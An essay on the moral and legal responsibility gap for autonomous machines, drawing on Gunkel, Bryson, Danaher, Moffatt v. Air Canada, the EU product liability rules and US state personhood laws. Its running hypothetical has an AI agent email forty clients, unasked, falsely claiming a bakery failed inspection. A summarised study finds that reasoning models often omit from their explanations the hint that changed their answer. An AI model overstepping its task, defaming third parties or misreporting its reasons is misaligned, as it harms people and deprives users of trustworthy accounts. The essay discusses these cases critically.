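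Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs hasn't taken autonomy seriously. He argues that engineers cannot "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot does, any more than parents can with their adult children. If the makers had any input into a given act, the robot wasn't truly autonomous. Champagne compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that decide for themselves where to fly. He asks whether we could justly blame a police officer who fired it for where the bullets went.

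The reply preserves the gap but makes it much rarer. Champagne says that we have not yet built robots of this kind, and his definition excludes Matthias's lifts and Gunkel's AlphaGo, whose makers had a great deal of input. Gunkel, however, wanted to write about machines that already existed. The revolver is also an awkward example, because most people would blame an officer for choosing to fire it into a crowd when he knows he can't aim it, and would also blame whoever issued it. Champagne himself recommends either not releasing such robots or requiring people to accept responsibility for them beforehand, and both proposals treat the release as the decision that someone has to answer for.

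This leaves Matthias with a narrower class of cases. A company tests a machine thoroughly, limits what it can do, warns its customers, and has good reason to expect that it will save lives. If the machine then learns something that no reasonable test would have revealed, and someone dies, perhaps nobody is to blame.

### Which kind of responsibility is missing

Even in that case, some kinds of responsibility remain. The machine clearly caused the death. Payment is also fairly easy to arrange. Under strict liability, the keeper of an escaped tiger pays for the injuries however strong the cage was, and legislators can make the maker or owner of a learning machine liable in the same way, or have an insurance fund pay. Matthias says he will not usually distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability. Königs does distinguish them, and adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage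 they caused even when they don't deserve blame.

Explanation is a harder case. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) names both answerability and accountability as interests that gaps can damage. The company can explain how it trained and tested the machine and why it thought the risk acceptable. But it may be unable to explain why the machine acted as it did in that instance, which a bereaved family may want to know. This can leave a partial gap, even if the company was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. This is more useful than treating them as a single gap because each may need a different remedy.

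The gap is clearest in blame, and the legal philosopher John Danaher has given the best-known account of why it matters. When someone suffers harm, people want to find a wrongdoer and punish him in proportion to what he did. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. Robots don't deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, or won't deserve enough to match the injury. People will then want a punishment that nobody deserves, which Danaher calls a "retribution gap". Compensation can't fill it, because money doesn't satisfy the wish to see someone guilty punished. He worries that people will pick scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that gives them nobody to punish.

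Danaher is predicting how people will feel, so he can be right even if no one has escaped a punishment they deserved. Königs replies that courts can still punish the careless and the malicious, and he doesn't think anyone should cater to the desire for retribution beyond that. But a wrongly convicted engineer would have reason to care about that desire whether or not it was justified. Danaher's argument supports protecting people from unfair blame after an accident, but it gives little reason to think that someone must be guilty.

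Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, gives a reason that doesn't depend on public anger. He holds that respecting an enemy requires someone to be responsible for the decision to kill them, and that killing without such responsibility treats people like vermin. Königs answers that armies can show respect in other ways, above all by avoiding civilian deaths, and that they might need autonomous weapons to do so. That is a strong answer if the weapons do save civilians. Sparrow could still say that the family of someone killed by a machine has a complaint if no human decided on the killing, even if fewer people died overall.

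### Whether a gap would be a problem

Several philosophers think worries about a responsibility gap are misplaced. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates one. Königs allows that gaps may occur but thinks they are harmless. The usual worry is that people will stop taking care if they can't be blamed. Königs argues that the incentive to take care remains, because gaps arise only where people did take care and careless people can still be blamed.

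Huzeyfe Demirtas, whose doctoral dissertation Champagne quotes, compares a soldier who deploys an AI weapon with one who shoots an arrow. If the archer took every reasonable precaution and the arrow killed the wrong person, she isn't responsible, and Demirtas sees no special difficulty in the AI case. Champagne objects that an arrow can go wrong only by malfunctioning, whereas an autonomous system can do harm while working as designed. This difference makes it harder to choose precautions, but it doesn't explain why a soldier who chose them well should be to blame.

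In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some gaps. Some choices leave a person guilty whatever she does, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Passing such a choice to a machine could spare her the burden. But the hospital would still have to decide beforehand how the machine should choose, so some of the burden would shift to the people making that decision.

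Champagne's main reply to Königs is that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. So nobody, he argues, can consistently accept that gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. Königs had anticipated this reply, writing that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, he would simply say that there are no gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but it doesn't resolve their original disagreement, because both would still have to decide whether anything has gone morally wrong when a careful company's machine kills someone.

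Champagne's better argument is that robots, unlike hurricanes, are avoidable. Somebody chooses to put the machine on the road, which is a good reason to demand that they justify the decision in advance. If the justification is sound, it is hard to see what further blame is missing. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise locate the problem in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology.

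### Machines that give reasons

Following Ricoeur, Gunkel treats responsibility as an ability to respond. He says AlphaGo and Tay lack this ability, which gives him a further reason to deny that they are responsible. AlphaGo could not answer questions about its moves against Lee Sedol, so the programmers and commentators had to explain them.

Tay replied to people all day, so if it is an example of a system that cannot respond, Gunkel must mean more by responding than producing a reply. One thing missing, according to Rigley (2022) in *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, was reasons, because a machine asked why it did something could offer at best a history of causes. Today's language models readily give reasons, but it is hard to know whether those reasons had anything to do with the output.

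Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The figures may differ for newer models, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what changed a model's answer.

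People also misreport their reasons, often sincerely, and we don't conclude that they can't answer for themselves. But unlike a machine, a person who gives a false account still owes a true one, and others can hold her to it. Ricoeur's definition includes this obligation as well as the ability to answer for oneself. Suppose a bank uses a language model to refuse a woman a loan, and the model's output gives her income as the reason when her postcode made the difference. She may raise her income over the next year and still be refused. The bank owes her the real reason, and can look for it by rerunning her application with a different postcode.

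## Three ways to assign responsibility for what machines do

Suppose Ines, who runs a small catering firm, gives a personal AI agent access to her email so it can chase late deliveries. One night a bread order doesn't arrive, and the agent emails forty of her clients from her account to say that the bakery has failed a hygiene inspection. There was no inspection, and nobody had asked the agent to write to the clients. By the end of the week the bakery has lost three contracts, and its owner wants to know who is responsible.

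In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel considers three responses to the responsibility gap and thinks each has drawbacks. People can go on treating every machine as a tool, which he calls instrumentalism 2.0. They can also assign some responsibility to the machine, or spread responsibility over all the people and machines involved.

### Instrumentalism 2.0

Joanna Bryson made the best-known case for treating robots as tools in an essay with the deliberately harsh title "Robots Should Be Slaves". Gunkel quotes her argument that robots are "entirely our responsibility" because people design, manufacture, own and operate them. She adds that people determine a robot's goals even when they do so very indirectly, by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. This is her answer to Matthias, since it means that somebody chose how a machine would learn even when it learns something harmful.

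Bryson would hold Ines and the company that built the agent responsible. Ines gave it her email account. The company let it write to dozens of people without asking first, although it must have known that such systems sometimes make things up. Both made choices that they can explain and change. But the bakery can't use this view to decide how to divide the blame between them, and the view is compatible with terms of service that leave all the blame with Ines.

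Gunkel's first worry is that developers who have to answer for everything a learning machine does may become too cautious to release one. He grants that this caution might be good, as it is in testing medicines, which greatly weakens the objection. The risk of deterring developers is a reason to limit the damages they pay, but not a reason to think someone else is responsible.

Legislators already treat the two questions separately. The Chinese writer Wang Xie (2026), in *该不该给AI发身份证？* ("Should AI get an identity card?"), describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers of the most advanced models from civil claims, even over a disaster that killed or injured more than a hundred people. The protection would apply only if the developer had published its safety rules beforehand and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Someone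 could support the bill for Gunkel's reason and still think the developer morally responsible for the deaths.

Gunkel also objects that Bryson's proposal creates a class of servants, which he thinks could harm human society whatever the robots feel. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that nobody worries about a refrigerator working around the clock, but that people will worry about robots they empathise with. Gunkel replies that this has already happened with quite unfriendly machines. US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their units' robots names and battlefield promotions, risked their lives to save them, and mourned them. He also borrows an argument from Kant, who thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it affects how people treat one another.

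The argument needs evidence that ordering robots around makes people harsher to other people, and the example of the soldiers shows only that people get attached to robots. Bryson can answer that makers should avoid building robots that invite attachment. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, whom Wang also discusses, object to the comparison itself. They think that it insults people who were enslaved, and that the debate draws attention away from the low-paid workers who label data for AI systems.

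Gunkel returned to this theme in Tenderium's interview *When AI Answers Back* (September 2026), which ended on the question of how AI that acts on people's behalf can be useful without recreating the relationship between master and servant. The question applies more directly to Ines's agent than to a battlefield robot, because the agent writes in her name.

### Machine ethics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would one day cause a catastrophe. They wanted engineers to prepare by building machines with "functional morality". Such a machine can weigh ethical considerations well enough to behave acceptably, even if it understands little or nothing of what it is doing. Michael and Susan Anderson went further, suggesting that computers might follow an ethical theory better than most humans, who reason inconsistently and struggle with the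 amount of information involved.

Functional morality would have helped the bakery. If the company had built the agent to check damaging claims about a named business, and to ask Ines before writing to many people at once, the message would probably never have gone out. Such constraints don't make a machine accountable, but Gunkel goes further and writes that when a machine makes the decision, it makes sense to hold it at least partly accountable as well as to constrain it.

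Gunkel takes one objection to machine ethics from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who warned of a "bureaucracy of mind" in which people apply rules without judgement. A clerk who says "I just follow the rules" has stopped aiming for a good result and aims only to follow the procedure. Gunkel expects a rule-following robot to be like this clerk. But Winograd was describing people, and the clerk gave up judgement he could have used, whereas the robot may never have had any. Winograd's warning applies better to Ines, if she stops reading what the agent sends in her name because it has rules for that.

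Coeckelbergh objected in 2010 that robots which follow moral rules without fear, compassion or care would resemble psychopaths, who lack empathy but can appear normal. He called such robots "morally blind" because they couldn't tell what is of value. Ronald Arkin, who designs control systems for military robots, considers the lack of emotion an improvement, because the robot would be governed by strict rules and have no emotional stake in the fight. These positions are compatible. An agent that reliably avoids slander is good enough for the bakery, even if it doesn't care about the baker. If it does slander the baker, its lack of care matters more, because an apology from something that can't feel regret is worth very little.

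Both objections also assume a machine that follows explicit rules. Today's language models learn much of their behaviour from examples, so they can deal with situations no programmer listed. That makes them less like Winograd's clerk, but it also makes their behaviour harder to check in advance.

Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology opens a responsibility gap, considers how people might hold a machine responsible in his 2021 article *Artificial Moral Responsibility*. He draws on theories that divide responsibility into several practices, some of which might extend to machines. On such a view, people could demand an explanation from the agent, correct it, or restrict what it may do. Ines could cut off its access to her email, and the company could retrain it. These steps are sensible, but people do much the same with a dog that bites, and they would not restore the bakery's contracts.

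*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes a more radical argument. Anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment to the people who hear it, for example to back the claim up or withdraw it. Ines never claimed that the bakery had failed an inspection, and no engineer at the company had heard of the bakery. Treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy therefore doesn't explain who has the commitment, and the chatbot itself looks like the best candidate. So either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader idea of responsibility. But the clients read the message as coming from Ines. Once she learns of it, she owes them a correction, even though the claim was never hers, and she can give one without anyone deciding whether the chatbot spoke.

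### Companies as a model

Gunkel returns to corporations to explain how a machine could have legal responsibilities. The law treats Google and IBM as persons because this is useful, and lawmakers could do the same for an AI system without settling what goes on inside it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026), the philosopher John Dewey took a similarly practical view a century ago and rejected the search for a "real entity" behind the corporation.

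Gunkel has kept to this position. Wang summarises his book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) as saying that legal personhood depends on recognition by the state, so whether to extend it to robots is in principle a legal choice. Gunkel opposes the compromise of adapting old slave law to make robots a third category between persons and things. Wang also reports a critic's complaint that Gunkel declares a stalemate on the practical question of whether to grant robots legal personhood.

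The economist Shruti Rajagopalan has found a serious weakness in the comparison. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include Roman associations, Hindu idols, rivers and companies. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. If the bakery sued a catering company, the company's directors would have to respond and its assets could cover the damages. Before the bakery could usefully sue the agent, someone would have to give the agent money and appoint a person to speak for it, so the bakery would again be dealing with people.

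The European Parliament took up this idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then have to compensate for the damage they caused. Wang notes that the same resolution proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Either could pay victims without creating a new kind of person. In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 countries wrote to the Commission to oppose the new status. Critics feared that manufacturers would use it to pass their responsibility to the robots. The EU never adopted it.

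Others have since revived the idea of personhood for AI. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can confer where accountability requires it, without first agreeing on what a person is. The proposal is most useful when nobody can find an agent's owner. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose giving AI either human or corporate personhood, and want natural persons to stay in control. If every agent had a registered owner, personhood would rarely be the only remedy.

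### Hybrid responsibility

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson defines the agent as the combination of people and things that carries out an activity, rejecting the assumption that agents are always individuals. His "extended agency theory" develops Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which describes both people and objects as participants in a network. Hanson thinks it unwise to call machines morally responsible in their own right while their mental qualities are in doubt, and he proposes joint responsibility. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, similarly wants ethics to deal with "human-technological associations". Gunkel also places Johnson in this group, because she evaluates designer, system and user together.

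This approach suits accidents with many small causes. Gunkel cites a study of 100 accidents at sea in which Wagenaar and Groenewegen found that the people involved could rarely have foreseen the outcome, because there were so many causes and the information was spread over so many people. The bakery's losses are a little like those accidents, since Ines gave the agent more access than it needed, the company tested it too little on complaints about suppliers, and some of her clients passed the rumour on without checking it.

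Hanson's theory makes it easy to include the agent among the causes of the message, but it does not explain how much of the responsibility an agent could take.

Gunkel also objects that somebody still has to decide which part of the responsibility belongs to the machine and which to everyone else. He adds that participants can shift responsibility to protect themselves. At Nuremberg, defendants blamed their superiors and said they had followed orders. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, officials blamed "a few bad apples" in the lower ranks. Gunkel writes that after the financial crisis of 2008, nobody could identify who was responsible because the trade in mortgage securities had been so complex.

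Two of these examples are weaker than they look. The judges at Nuremberg did not accept superior orders as a defence. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators found companies that had misled investors, despite the complexity. Bank of America agreed in 2014 to pay $16.65 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities and related conduct, and other banks also made large settlements. But the banks paid the money and very few executives went on trial, so Gunkel is closer to the truth about blame than about compensation.

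Courts also routinely divide responsibility. In many legal systems, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who then settle their shares among themselves. Under such a rule, the bakery would not have to wait while Ines and the company argued over their shares.

Blame is harder to deal with when it moves downwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the term to the current advice that every AI agent in a company should have a named human owner. That owner may be an employee who didn't design the agent, can't fully inspect it and had little power to stop it. If Ines had told an assistant to monitor the agent, she might now be blaming the assistant.

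In a paper also called *Mind the Gap*, Trystan Goetze traces the responsibility gap to the causal distance between designers and outcomes, the dilution of agency in large teams, and the difficulty of predicting what an autonomous system will do. His solution is moral entanglement, in which people are so closely tied to an outcome, through a role or relationship, that they ought to take responsibility for it even if they are not to blame. A parent, for example, apologises and pays when a child breaks a neighbour's window. Similarly, the developers of an autonomous system should explain, apologise and help repair the harm it causes, because building such systems is their profession.

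Goetze's idea answers Gunkel's worry that responsibility will vanish better than his worry about how to divide it. It identifies people who must come forward even when the network is too complex for anyone to apportion fault. But Ines is also entangled with the message, and it doesn't settle which of them should pay more. The idea depends, too, on professionals accepting the obligation, which they have a financial reason to resist.

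### Current law

Courts and legislators have mostly kept responsibility with people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in the words of the British Columbia tribunal that heard the case, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the tribunal did not need to ask who controlled each sentence the chatbot produced. Ines's case is harder because she bought her agent from someone else.

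The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just because the machine learned the harmful behaviour later, the situation at the centre of Matthias's argument. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss, so the bakery would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

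Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from recognising AI, weather, plants or astronomical objects as legal persons. Tennessee excluded AI from its definition of a person in April 2026, according to Orrick. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, he says he wants to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI.

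Such a law removes one excuse but doesn't establish who is liable. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would bar AI systems from bearing liability, place liability on their users, and require developers to prioritize safety (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Ines would then be the obvious person to sue, although the company had more control over how the agent behaved. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that none of the state laws and bills includes an expiry date or a scientific review. He would let lawmakers refuse personhood now but require them to reconsider later.

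Lawyers can also hold people responsible through the rules that make employers answer for employees. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that an "AI agent" is not a legal agent, because it cannot give legal assent or take on duties. Gervais and Nay think the law can still treat some AI conduct as intentional and attribute it to people or companies, without making the AI a person (*The Phantom Agent*, 2026). That would help with claims that require proof of intent. Senator Ruben Gallego warned at a September 2026 hearing that a company might otherwise escape such a claim because the AI had acted by itself.

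Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. This allegation concerns what the company told the public, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted a particular conversation.

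### Who decides

Gunkel does not choose between the three responses. He concludes that any assignment of responsibility is a decision, "quite literally a cut", and that people are responsible for making it. Legislators who make Ines liable should therefore be able to say why they chose her and not the company. This is a useful reminder, but what the bakery, Ines and the company each did limits which decisions are fair. A law that made the bakery bear the whole loss would still be unfair.

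In *The Machine Question*, Gunkel had already written that "we, and we alone" are responsible for deciding who belongs to the moral community. Coeckelbergh replied that this overstates how much control people have, because the way they relate to other beings depends on language, culture and technology, and develops without anyone choosing it. He also found the position inconsistent, since Gunkel objects to humans setting the criteria for membership but still leaves the decision to them.

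Coeckelbergh is persuasive about attitudes. Nobody decided that people should thank chatbots, and Gunkel told Tenderium that people can't help anthropomorphising, which he regards as a feature of social life, not a defect. Liability is more open to choice, since a legislature can write a rule and set the date it takes effect. The complaint about human-centredness also has less force against liability rules, because Gunkel was objecting to people who set the criteria in their own favour, and holding humans liable for what machines do hardly favours humans.
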